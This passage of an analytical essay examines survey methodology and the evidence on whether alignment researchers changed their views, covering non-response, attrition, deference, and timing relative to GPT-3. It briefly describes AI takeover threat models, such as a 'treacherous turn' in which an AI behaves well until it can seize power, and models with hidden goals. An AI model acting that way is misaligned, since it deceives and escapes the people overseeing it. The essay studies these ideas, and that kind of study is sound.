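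Any narrower range requires an assumption about the 60 people who did not respond. Using 69% for the whole group assumes that they would have answered like the respondents. A weaker assumption is that they were no more likely than the respondents to have lowered their estimate, perhaps because people whose views had changed found the questions more interesting. The share among all 135 is then between 39% and 69%. But people who had stopped believing in the superintelligence scenario may have seen less point in the survey, and if so the share is between 69% and 83%. Both explanations are plausible, so it seems safer to assume only that the two groups did not differ greatly. If between 50% and 85% of the 60 had lowered their estimate, the share among all 135 was between 61% and 76%.

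A majority of the 135 would have lowered their estimate if only 16 of the 60, or 27%, had done so. We can therefore be fairly safe in concluding that most of the researchers invited would have reported a fall, but not that about seven in ten would have. Neither conclusion covers people who left the field before August 2020, because they were not invited.

### The argument over AI Impacts' 15%

The same calculation gives a much wider range for AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more, but only 15% of the people contacted took part. Among everyone contacted, the share who hold that view could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%.

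A low response rate makes a large error possible but not certain. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the non-response rate and the size of the bias. The bias depends on whether the people who answer differ from the rest on the question at hand. For example, people who do volunteer work are more willing to answer surveys, so surveys overestimate how common volunteering is. Giving more weight to under-represented groups doesn't correct this, because volunteers are more willing to answer than non-volunteers of the same age, sex and so on.

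Katja Grace made the case for the AI Impacts survey in an October 2025 *FAQ* on the AI Impacts blog. The invitation describes the topic as "the future of AI progress" and doesn't mention risk. Respondents receive $50 for about 16 minutes, which gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to answer. Extinction first comes up on the third page, and only around 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering any. Of those who answer at least one, 95% reach the end.

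Grace's best argument rests on respondents who had discussed smarter-than-human machines a few times at most. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% among those who had thought about the subject a lot. Enthusiasts may well be overrepresented among the respondents, but excluding them doesn't lower the median.

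This does not deal with people who decline to take part because they object to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that respondents have to assume someone will eventually build high-level machine intelligence. Dietterich has plainly thought about the subject, so answers from people who haven't are a poor substitute for his. If many well-informed sceptics also declined, the survey would overstate how worried AI researchers are.

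In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who didn't want to take part to say why. Only 12 replied, and two of them had motives related to their opinions, such as not wanting to help people who campaign to slow AI down. Grace suggests that such motives might account for something like 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks this unlikely. If all of those people would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received. According to AI Impacts, that answer is 5%, the same as the reported median. Non-response on that scale therefore wouldn't change the median, but 12 replies are too few to rule out a larger share.

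Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She expected the survey to attract junior people. AI Impacts looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person, and people in industry 61% as likely. But the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in both industry and academia, and citations made no significant difference to timelines, so probably neither imbalance matters much. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, did take part, but regretted it because he thought the questions encouraged baseless speculation about extinction.

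RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked AI researchers an open question about what worries them most, and only 3% mentioned existential risk. This result and the 5% median could both be right, even if the same people had answered both surveys. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which they may consider almost certain.

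### Surveys whose topic everyone knows

Little of Grace's defence applies to surveys of alignment researchers. A vague invitation would not hide the topic from people who work on it every day, and they often know the sponsor personally. Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004), in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, start from a theory that refusals bias a survey when its topic affects the decision to take part. *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error* cites their experiment as evidence that people respond more readily to surveys on topics that interest them, and notes that the sponsor matters too. When a researcher known for pessimism sends colleagues two questions about catastrophe, as Bensinger did in 2021, they can decide whether to answer based on both the topic and the sender.

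The comparison with people who have barely thought about the subject is not possible either, since the field has no such people. Payment could help, especially with busy or sceptical researchers, but $50 may not persuade a well-paid employee of an AI company. A low drop-out rate would be reassuring only about people who had started the survey.

Interest in the topic should bias who answers surveys of alignment researchers less than it might for AI researchers at large, because everyone in the field is interested. Those who answer probably still differ from those who don't in how busy they are, what they think of the sponsor, and whether they consider probabilities of catastrophe meaningful. Several of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* did not consider such probabilities meaningful, and people who share that view may well skip a questionnaire that asks for little else. It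 is hard to say whether their absence makes the field look more or less worried.

AI Impacts' comparison of respondents with non-respondents would work better in a small field. With 135 names, someone could look up what the 60 non-respondents had published about AI risk and check whether they had been more optimistic, or had changed their minds more often, than those who replied. The organisers could also telephone ten of them and ask a single question. Ten answers would not settle much, but they would be the first information about a group whose views the calculation above treated as completely unknown.

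### Conversions that end in departure

Departures could hide many changes of view. For example, a field might have 100 researchers who all have a P(doom) of 50% in 2020. If 40 of them have changed their minds by 2026 and most of those 40 have quit, a survey of the researchers who remain would miss most of the changes.

| P(doom) in 2026 | Researchers | Left the field | Still in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
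| Fell to 10% | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Rose to 90% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Still 50% | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Total | 100 | 34 | 66 |

A repeat survey of the 66 researchers who stayed will find 12 converts, or 18%. Among the original 100, 40 converted, including 28 of the 34 who left. The average P(doom) is 45% among those who stayed and 42% among all 100, so the averages give little sign that anything is missing. Using the worst-case calculation, the organisers could say only that between 12 and 46 of the original 100 had changed their minds.

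The National Research Council points out that panels have an advantage, because organisers can compare the earlier answers of people who drop out with those of people who stay. That would not help in this example, since all 100 gave the same answer in 2020. Organisers can use earlier answers to see whether the most worried people are leaving, but not whether someone left because they changed their mind after the last survey they answered.

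A survey of those who stayed could also err in the other direction and exaggerate conversion, if people whose views hadn't changed left more often than converts. *I'm leaving AI alignment* announced a departure in March 2020, five months before the survey that produced the 69%. The main reason was lack of funding, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the author had become less concerned. Departures for lack of funding may be common in a field where many people depend on short grants.

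Nobody has counted how many departures follow a change of mind. Garriga-Alonso's is visible because he published his reasons and Transformer reported them, but others say nothing for years. *Changing the world for the worse* describes its writer's decision to quit a job in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and that supports much work on AI risk. The writer was "burned out and disillusioned" and left in November 2022, the month in which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and ChatGPT appeared. Anyone who knew only the date might have blamed language models. The writer explained the decision publicly only much later. They may not have been a researcher, but the delay shows how long a reason for leaving can stay private.

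Some people who lose hope in technical alignment may stay in the field but move to policy work or campaign for a pause. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo writes that the safety movement has become less focused on technical alignment, partly because "a bunch of people" seem to think technical progress is hopeless, which he considers unreasonable. A survey of technical researchers would miss anyone who had made such a move, though a survey of everyone working on AI risk would still reach them.

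To account for people who leave, a survey's organiser can fix the list of people at the first date and follow them wherever they go. For example, the organiser could list everyone on the safety teams' web pages in 2020 and write to them at their current addresses. Some would not reply, especially those glad to leave, but the organiser would at least know how many were missing.

### Who writes about changing their mind

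Retrospective essays overrepresent changes of view, since people whose views have hardly changed seldom write them. A writer who changed three beliefs and kept twenty will also spend most of the essay on the three.

People who write a lot also become more prominent in the field's history. *What just happened?* traces the arguments of the 2010s mainly through Paul Christiano's posts, because he recorded his thinking in detail. Its author says that Dario Amodei and another researcher, Carl Shulman, had similar ideas but published little about them at the time. If Amodei's views changed in those years, a historian would have far less evidence of it than for Christiano.

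People whose views have moved in either direction may keep quiet because of their jobs. An employee of an AI company who becomes more worried may not want to criticise the employer, and someone at a nonprofit that raises money to prevent catastrophe may not want to say that catastrophe now looks unlikely. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years as a safety researcher there, called the race towards AGI "a very risky gamble" in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Without an earlier record of his views, nobody can tell whether he had become more worried or had become freer to say so.

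The best figures on how many changes of mind stay private come from outside alignment research. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021), Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues asked 316 scientists, many of them psychologists, whether they had lost confidence in any of their own published findings. Forty-four per cent had, but only 17% of the cases were on the public record. Among those who had kept quiet, 68% didn't feel sure enough, 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention to matter, 33% worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings, and 24% worried about how others would see them. Respondents came through social media and mailing lists, so people who had lost confidence in a finding may have been more likely to answer, and 44% may be too high.

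Alignment researchers could reply that their community is different because it rewards people for changing their minds in public, and this is partly true. Readers thanked Jenner for doing so, and *I'm leaving AI alignment* is, according to its author, their most popular article on LessWrong. Forum posts also don't need a co-author's consent, and a writer who is unsure can give a probability, such as 60%.

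But few psychology researchers came forward when Rohrer and colleagues invited them to publish statements about findings they no longer believed because of their own mistakes. Only 13 statements arrived, even though public comments were overwhelmingly positive and the project's website had around 4,700 page views. In the anonymous survey, about 12% of the 316 respondents (some 38 people) described a case that would have qualified. Fear of losing respect may be exaggerated, since participants in the *No harm in being self-corrective* experiments trusted self-critical researchers no less than others. Those experiments measured the public's reaction, though, and an alignment researcher is more likely to worry about how an employer or funder would react.

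If the community does reward changes of mind, published essays become a worse guide to how common those changes are. Suppose 100 of the field's 1,000 researchers have converted. If 17% of the converts write about it, as in Rohrer and colleagues' survey, and 1% of the other 900 write to say that their views are much the same, there will be 17 essays by converts and 9 by everyone else. Converts will have written 65% of the essays, although they make up 10% of the field. If praise then doubles the share of converts who write, they will have written 34 of 43 essays, or 79%. Readers would learn more about why people converted, but estimates of the number of converts based on the essays would be less accurate.

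## A small population whose members influence one another

Many people who answer surveys of alignment researchers know each other. They share offices, read the same forums and comment on each other's questionnaires. Rohin Shah, for example, gave feedback to the organisers of the August 2020 survey of threat models and the May 2021 survey of risk.

A small field makes it easier to find out what alignment researchers believe, because organisers can survey a large share of them. But people also use surveys to learn about AI itself, reasoning that if 44 well-informed researchers see a serious danger, there probably is one. That inference is weaker in a small field, because researchers who have learned from each other can all be wrong for the same reason.

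### Describing what the group believes

When organisers draw a random sample of n people from a population of N, the typical sampling error is the usual textbook figure multiplied by

√((N − n)/(N − 1)).

Statisticians call this factor the finite-population correction. It gets smaller as organisers reach more of the population, because only the people they missed leave any doubt about the average. If everyone answers, the factor is zero, and if 75 people answer out of a million, it is almost exactly 1. For the 75 who answered out of the 135 people Clarke and colleagues invited in 2020, it is

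√(60/134) = 0.67,

so random sampling error shrinks by a third. The standard error of the 69% who reported lowering their estimate of the superintelligence scenario would fall from 5.3 points to 3.6.

But those 75 people chose to reply, and the correction doesn't remove any bias this may have caused. It also applies only to the 135 people on the list. An estimate for all 400 people in the 2022 headcount requires setting N to 400, which gives a factor of 0.90 and reduces the error by only a tenth.

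How the respondents arrived at their opinions does not matter here. If all 75 had copied their numbers from one colleague, the results would still be an accurate record of what they believed.

### Treating the answers as evidence about AI

Copying matters a great deal to someone who wants to learn about AI from the same numbers. If 44 people make unrelated mistakes, most of the mistakes cancel out in the average. Mistakes that they share don't cancel out. The number of independent opinions that would be as informative as n related ones is

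n/(1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between any two people's errors. An error here means the distance between a person's estimate and the one they would give if they had all the relevant evidence and reasoned well. For the 44 people who answered Bensinger's survey, a correlation of 0.1 would give

44/(1 + 43 × 0.1) = 8.3,

so their answers would be worth about eight independent opinions.

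Even a correlation of 0.1 between people's errors can mean a fairly large shared mistake. Suppose the 44 people's estimates of the risk differ from each other with a standard deviation of 24 points, and what they have all read and heard has pushed every estimate off in the same direction, typically by 8 points. The correlation between their errors is then 0.1. Their average will typically be about 9 points off, compared with less than 4 if their errors were independent.

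Asking more people from the same community hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand researchers provide only as much information as 9.9 independent opinions, and adding more researchers can't raise that above ten. At 0.3, the 44 respondents provide about as much as three. Nobody has measured the correlation for alignment researchers, and measuring it from a single survey would be very hard, because a shared mistake shifts all the answers equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The wide disagreement in the 2020 and 2021 surveys therefore doesn't show that the respondents had no mistakes in common.

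### The same people in two surveys

Both lists of invitees included FHI, MIRI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy. Bensinger's also included OpenAI and DeepMind, while the list used by Clarke and colleagues instead included eight other organisations, most of them small. Bensinger noted in the comments on his results that Clarke and colleagues had tried to invite only people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI, while he had invited anyone who researched long-term AI topics.

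Some people probably answered both surveys, but nobody outside can tell who, since the published answers carry no names. A rough calculation suggests how many there might be. Assume that both groups of respondents were random samples from a common pool of 150 people. Half of the pool answered in 2020, so about half of the 44 people who answered in 2021 would have done so too:

44 × 75/150 = 22.

The real number could be lower, because several organisations were on only one of the lists. It could also be higher, because people who are inclined to answer surveys about AI risk would tend to answer both.

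Because of this overlap, the 2021 survey is not an independent replication of the 2020 one. If the 22 people who answered twice were unusually worried about AI, they would have raised both averages, and the surveys would agree partly because the same people answered both. The two surveys don't form a panel either, because nobody can match the answers of the people who replied twice, and the questions were different.

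Future surveys of alignment researchers could track changes of view by linking each person's answers across surveys, but that would make it hard to keep respondents anonymous. Suppose 150 people are spread evenly over six employers and three kinds of work. Someone who knows a respondent's employer and kind of work has narrowed them down to about eight people. Knowing whether they joined before or after a certain year could leave about four. If the linked answers then show a P(doom) that fell from 60% to 10%, any colleague who knows that person will probably recognise them. The people whose views changed most, whom a panel is meant to find, would be the easiest to identify.

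Even unlinked answers can reveal who gave them. Bensinger's chart marks employers by colour and kinds of work by shape, and only five points belong to MIRI. Berg and colleagues published the anonymised answers of about 125 people, of whom only four called themselves conservative.

One solution is for somebody outside the field to keep the names and publish only totals, such as how many people's estimates rose or fell by more than 20 points. But readers would be unable to check the totals, and fewer people could help with the analysis. The organisers of the 2020 survey had promised that only the three of them would see the raw answers, and they later found this frustrating because they wanted more people to help.

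### The dispute over the 2026 Summit

An argument about the February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security focused mainly on shared influences. The organisers described the respondents as leaders and key thinkers in existential risk and AI safety. They reported that 43 of the 59 wanted more effort to prevent a group of humans from taking over with AI's help, and called this the strongest consensus about where resources should go.

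A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for sharing the outlook of one intellectual cluster, which the critic associated with effective altruism and two of its shared office spaces, in Berkeley and Oxford. The reading list included memos that high-status members of the cluster had written for the event, arguing that human takeover deserved more attention. In the critic's view, the organisers had invited people who already leaned one way, given them these memos, polled them and then announced that the field's leaders agreed. The critic guessed that the cluster accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

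An organiser accepted that the event selected for people who care about existential risk, and that some attendees had seen the agenda and the memos before they answered, but thought the effect was small. The staff had recommended memos only at the start, and soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Attendees voted heavily for memos about the risks of AI that does what its owners want, while some staff-recommended memos got fewer votes. Before the event, the organiser had also heard people disagree about how to divide resources, which was part of the reason for the survey, so many attendees would already have had opinions. The organiser didn't have the full data but thought it likely that many people had answered before they read any memos and before the full agenda came out.

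Another commenter said the critic had not meant selection for caring about existential risk. Several other groups also care about it, including people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers, people who study how societies and many AI systems interact, and people around Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of these five groups were "decently" represented. The commenter thought a better test would be whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus, and expected the Summit to do moderately well on it.

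The memos don't affect the survey's accuracy as a description of its respondents. In February 2026, 43 of those 59 people did want more work on human takeover, wherever they got the idea. The memos matter if someone takes this result as evidence that human takeover is neglected, because the 43 experts may not have reached that view independently. Suppose one persuasive memo had changed the answers of 20 of them. Without it, only 23 people would have favoured more work, or 39% of respondents instead of 73%. There would be nothing wrong with the other 20 finding the memo convincing, but a reader would do better to assess the memo's argument directly than to treat their answers as 20 independent judgments.

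The organisers' write-up makes double counting even easier. It separately lists points of broad agreement drawn from themes in the attendees' memos, including that risks such as permanent authoritarian rule deserve far more attention. A reader could easily mistake this list for independent confirmation of the poll, but the memos may have influenced the poll answers.

Neither the critic nor the organiser said how many people had read the memos before answering. Online forms usually record submission times, so the organisers could compare answers from before and after the memos were available. A large difference would support the critic, though people who respond early may differ from those who respond late. It would be better to ask the same question before and after the reading.

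### What researchers think their colleagues think

The claim that "everyone has updated" is a guess about other people's beliefs. Berg and colleagues' 2024 survey is the best test of how well alignment researchers make such guesses. Respondents first rated statements of the form "I think X", where X might be that AGI will arrive within five years. Later they rated "I think the alignment research community as a whole believes X" for the same values of X.

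Respondents were wrong about several of their colleagues' important beliefs. Most didn't expect AGI within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They expected colleagues to see alignment research and work on making AI more capable as incompatible goals, but most respondents disagreed. They were also more optimistic about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. They overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much their colleagues valued high intelligence, as opposed to qualities like a strong work ethic and the ability to collaborate.

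However, they correctly judged which research directions their colleagues found promising, placing interpretability and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) at the top and theoretical work near the bottom. A likely reason for this difference is that researchers can see what their colleagues work on from papers, job adverts and grants, but have to infer timelines and hopes from conversation and from the few people who write about them.

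A serious objection to counting these guesses as wrong is that respondents may have been guessing about people outside the sample. Berg and colleagues compared the guesses with the answers of the people who took the survey, most of whom were under 30 and fairly new to the field. A respondent asked about "the community as a whole" may have thought of senior staff at AI companies, many of whom probably never saw the questionnaire. If those staff did expect AGI within five years, the guess could have been right about the community and wrong only about the sample. This objection is less convincing for the guesses about research directions, since the same respondents judged the same sample accurately on those.

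A claim about how colleagues' views have changed is harder to get right than a claim about their present views, because it requires guessing what they thought at two dates. If researchers underestimated their colleagues' optimism in 2024, people who only began to speak more openly in 2026 would have seemed to change their minds. Suppose 100 researchers have always thought that significant progress was likely, but each believes that the other 99 are pessimists. Three of them publish hopeful essays, others say that they agree, and within a few months all 100 sincerely report that the field has changed its mind, even though no one's opinion of alignment has changed.

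For this reason, a researcher's statement that "everyone" has become more optimistic or more worried is weak evidence about the field, even if the researcher knows many people in it. The researcher's account of which projects people have taken up or dropped is probably much more reliable.

### Deference to a few people

In free-response answers to Berg and colleagues' survey, people described the alignment community as small, insular and too strongly influenced by a few thought leaders. Berg and colleagues used a language model to summarise these answers, so the description may be smoother than what anyone wrote. Two years earlier, Sam Clarke, one of the organisers of the 2020 survey, had raised a similar worry in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022). He suspected that researchers were treating each other's timelines as independent when everything they knew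 came from "the same (e.g.) ten people", and he thought discussions of P(doom) might have the same problem.

In this community, deference means giving weight to what someone believes because you trust them, without examining their arguments. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* calls this reasonable, especially for people who don't yet know much about AI. With so many newcomers in alignment research, there must be a lot of it.

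For *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke and McCaffary (2023) asked forum users to name the three sources they relied on most. Ninety-one people answered in October 2022. The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondents themselves, each named at least twice as often as any other source. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, came next. Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments, so someone who consulted all three would have had fewer than three independent opinions.

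The respondents were volunteers, and not all of them were researchers. Some may have exaggerated their independence, since it is flattering to say that you rely on your own judgement. One commenter suggested that the results show only whom people claim to defer to. Another reader admitted that even views they thought were their own were strongly affected by having heard Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates.

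Treating deferred opinions as independent can make people far too confident. In the comments on Clarke's post, one reader describes a simple rule for someone who has no evidence of their own, which is to multiply their odds by the odds that the other person gives. Say you start at even odds that AGI will arrive before 2040, and three colleagues each tell you that it is 80% likely, which is odds of 4 to 1. If they worked this out separately, your odds should become

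4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1,

or about 98%. If all three got the figure from the same talk, you have heard one opinion, and you should be at 80%.

A second commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told them AI was about to reach some milestone. When the commenter asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so, and a couple of those people had heard it from Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind. The milestone arrived about a year later. The people who repeated the rumour were right to trust it, but they had added little or nothing to what Hassabis already knew.

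Deference affects counts of changed minds in the same way. Take a field of 100 researchers in which a prominent forecaster studies new evidence and brings her date for AGI forward by ten years. Forty others give her forecast half the weight in their own, so they each move by five years. The field's average moves by

(10 + 40 × 5)/100 = 2.1 years,

and a panel would correctly record that 41 people had changed their forecasts. But only one of them had looked at the evidence. If she made a mistake, all 41 changes are mistaken. The same can happen with published retrospectives. If ten more researchers wrote that Redwood Research had persuaded them, as it persuaded Erik Jenner, their essays would record ten real changes of mind resting on one organisation's argument.

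Asking people for their reasons only partly solves this. A person can repeat a technical argument they heard from someone they admire and believe the argument convinced them, when they would have accepted almost any argument from the same source. They may also never have heard the counterarguments. People can also react against someone they distrust. One commenter suggested that when an outside critic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that current methods can't produce AGI, researchers who distrust him may respond by expecting AGI even sooner. Their views would then shift in the same direction even though they weren't deferring to anyone.

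A commenter on Bensinger's survey proposed asking for two numbers, one for what a person would believe on the arguments alone and one that also takes other people's opinions into account. The commenter predicted that the second set of answers would be closer together. Some forecasters already separate the two. One writes in *Broad Timelines* that the probabilities they publish are closer to their view before deferring to others, "to avoid deference cascades", and that deferring would make their median date somewhat later. They add that the two are hard to separate completely, because their own view comes from talking to many people.

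## When views changed and whether language models changed them

Anyone who says that language models converted alignment researchers is making four claims:

1. Before GPT-3, most alignment researchers held one set of views.
2. Most alignment researchers later held a different set.
3. The same people moved from the old views to the new ones.
4. Language models made them move.

We can't tell whether the majority view changed, because nobody surveyed the field with the same question before and after GPT-3. Some researchers certainly changed their views, including Dalrymple and Chan, but nobody has tracked enough researchers to know whether most did. We can still use dates to learn something about what the field believed at the start and what could have changed people's views.

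### What the field believed before GPT-3

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper at the end of May 2020. Clarke and colleagues ran their survey that August, and it is the oldest survey of alignment researchers in AI Impacts' catalogue, so the first measurement of the field's views came after the model that people credit with changing them.

Earlier polls covered other groups. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) reports the results of an informal questionnaire passed around a conference in Oxford in July 2008. The median participant gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone before 2100. Participants also estimated the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and molecular nanotechnology, and many presumably specialised in something other than AI. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so 5% could be too high even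 for that audience.

The 2008 answers contain a hint about participants' threat models. Participants gave a median of 10% to an engineered pandemic that kills at least a billion people, but only 2% to one that kills everyone. For superintelligent AI, both medians were 5%, which suggests participants may have expected an AI that killed a billion people to go on to kill everyone. That expectation fits the early scenario of a single system taking over the world better than it fits war or misuse.

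The polls of 2012 to 2014 and of 2016 covered AI experts at large. The medians were 5% in 2008, 5% among AI researchers in 2016, 10% in August 2020 and 30% in May 2021. Each came from a different group answering a different question, so the medians don't show that people became steadily more worried. They also don't support the opposite account, given by researchers who credit language models with changing their views and mostly say they became less worried.

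Bensinger had tried to fill this gap in 2017 by writing down a guess, after talking to a researcher outside MIRI whom he trusted. He guessed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would give a probability above 10% that researchers will fail to solve some technical safety problem and the future will permanently lose much of its value as a result. He repeated the guess in the 2021 forum discussion that led to his survey, and the survey's question about too little research was close enough to test it.

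Nineteen technical and strategy researchers named one of those organisations as their employer, and 11 of them (58%) answered above 10%. Of the 15 who did technical work, 10 (67%) answered above 10%. Nobody named DeepMind, so the test covers at most four of the five organisations. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger wrote that the shortfall was probably due at least partly to a shift in the field since 2017, but that it also cast some doubt on his original guess.

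If the true share in 2021 had been 80%, and the 19 were a random sample, a result of 11 or fewer would come up about 2% of the time. For the technical researchers alone, 10 or fewer out of 15 would come up about 16% of the time. The guess was therefore probably too high for 2021, though this isn't certain. The survey can't be used to check the guess for 2017, because the answers would have been the same whether the share had fallen from 80% to 58% or had been 58% all along.

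People's memories of the period conflict. In July 2020 Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at FHI, answered questions in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. He remembered that a few years earlier, effective altruists who focused on the long-term future had felt strongly that the risk was very high and that AGI would probably arrive soon and suddenly. He also remembered people wondering whether a PhD in machine learning would take too long to be useful. He warned that his memory might be exaggerated, and said he was "a bit fuzzy" on what he himself had believed.

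Another participant in the thread, who had first talked to researchers in the area in mid-2016, mostly disagreed. They remembered MIRI's view and Christiano's coexisting, with neither especially prominent, and couldn't recall anyone seriously saying there was no time for a PhD. They had also shared an office for months with people whose views they thought "really off", without ever discussing those views with them. Two people in an office like that could easily form different impressions of what the field believed. Rohin Shah replied that his experience was closer to Garfinkel's.

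Other sources from before GPT-3 also suggest that views varied a good deal. After a conference on beneficial AGI, Ngo (2019) wrote in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* that he could now identify at least six arguments for working on AI safety, each of which a person could believe without the others. He had previously taken them for parts of one idea, and he later changed his mind again and merged several of them. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Shah gave a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe even without extra effort from people like him. According to *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, the interviewers found this figure unusually high. Shah expected AI to develop fairly gradually, with researchers correcting safety problems as they appeared.

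There is little evidence that most alignment researchers shared one set of views before GPT-3. Arguments for one famous scenario dominated what outsiders could read, but researchers could work on that scenario without thinking it likely. One reader of a 2019 essay on the subject had the impression that many people who worried about a sudden jump in AI's abilities put its probability below 50%, perhaps well below, but thought it worth preparing for.

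### Changes that came before GPT-3

Some of the change in views that people now credit to language models had begun by 2017. That April, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that senior staff now thought shorter timelines more likely. They cited AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human players using familiar methods and a lot of computing power. They also noted that talent and money were flowing into AI and that leading companies now openly aimed to build AGI. Research staff as a whole gave a moderately higher probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, though they had no consensus.

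The participant who disagreed with Garfinkel recalled that by the summer of 2017 people, including staff at key organisations, were already saying that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model of AI risk". In February 2018 Christiano published an essay arguing against a fast takeoff, and Garfinkel thought this essay had been quite influential. A series of published criticisms followed.

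Garfinkel's own objections came first, in a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* He described the standard disaster story, in which one system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other and its makers give it a goal only afterwards. The goal is too simple, and the system harms everyone by pursuing it. Garfinkel objected that machine learning roughly reverses this order, since developers use feedback to direct a system's behaviour while it gradually becomes more capable. He also questioned whether people's preferences were too subtle for machines to learn, because machine learning already worked for other things that nobody can specify precisely. His examples included recognising faces and flying a helicopter, but no language models.

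In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (May 2019) explained how much of Bostrom's case depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. A single AI system can gain a decisive advantage over the world only if it gets far ahead of every other system. People can't solve alignment by trial and error if they have no time to learn from the first error. A "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take over, is also more plausible after a jump, because with gradual progress people would probably see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail. Adamczewski noted that newer arguments didn't rely on a jump, and that some didn't rely on misalignment either. Christiano's two 2019 scenarios, in which many systems go wrong over a longer period, gave people who were already worried another reason for concern.

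By 2019, established researchers were saying similar things. AI Impacts interviewed four people that year, including Christiano and Shah, about why they were relatively optimistic. In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, Shah wrote that all four were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments and thought sudden jumps unlikely. The researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a talk in January 2020 and later published an edited transcript, *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020). In a note at the top, he wrote that his beliefs about AI risk had shifted moderately over the past year, and that in another year he expected to think many of the things he had said were dumb.

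In August 2020, about three months after GPT-3 became public, 69% of Clarke and colleagues' respondents said they had lowered their estimate of the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. A few may have changed their minds that summer, but it is very unlikely that most did, because many people had described the same shift before GPT-3 existed. The same participant in Garfinkel's thread also mentioned people who saw GPT-3 as evidence that AI would soon transform the world. That belief would shorten a person's timeline, but it is no obvious reason to abandon the classic scenario.

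GPT-2 is a slightly better candidate because OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and it changed Chan's mind about larger models. But MIRI's announcement, the talk of summer 2017, Christiano's essay and Garfinkel's lecture all came before GPT-2. If a technology started the movement away from the classic scenario, it was probably deep learning in general, with AlphaGo as its most famous product.

Ngo and Garfinkel also raised a less flattering explanation, that a community stays just as interested in AI while its reasons keep changing, perhaps because people want to keep their conclusion. Garfinkel called this "justification drift". Ngo thought it was weak evidence against the quality of the arguments, but he also passed on a comparison from Beth Barnes, a fellow researcher. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have given at least four different reasons to fear one, and they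 would have been right to worry even though some of those reasons would look silly today.

### The case for language models

Language models are a much more plausible cause of changes after 2020. Several writers, including Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso, name them as the cause. Shifts also seem to cluster after model releases. AI experts' timelines hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then shortened sharply by October 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Old arguments explain the timing of that change poorly, because a good argument can exist for years before people start to believe it. Garfinkel himself pointed out that people could have made the case for gradual progress a decade earlier, and that some had.

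Language models also bear on particular steps in the older arguments. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a programmer giving an AI a formal definition of success, and the AI then searching for anything that satisfied it, possibly including something terrible. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*, an essay written about ten years later, compares this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which takes a request in ordinary English and is good at writing the program the user meant. It argues that researchers once found it hard to imagine a general intelligence that didn't relentlessly maximise some formal goal, and that they should be less afraid of extinction because they can now imagine one easily. It still treats alignment as a real challenge, and doesn't rule out that such models have dangerous hidden goals.

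The same essay shows why a writer's stated cause may be incomplete. Its author admits to spending months inventing reasons why language models must be very dangerous, to justify a high P(doom) picked up from Yudkowsky's essays. They feared embarrassment and a loss of standing among their friends, and lowering the number felt "a little bit like I was leaving a religion". Reading Bostrom's book finally changed their mind. If this account is right, the evidence came from language models, but social pressure delayed its effect by months. Such delays weaken the argument from clustering, because a change of view shortly after one release may be a late reaction to an earlier one, or to something else.

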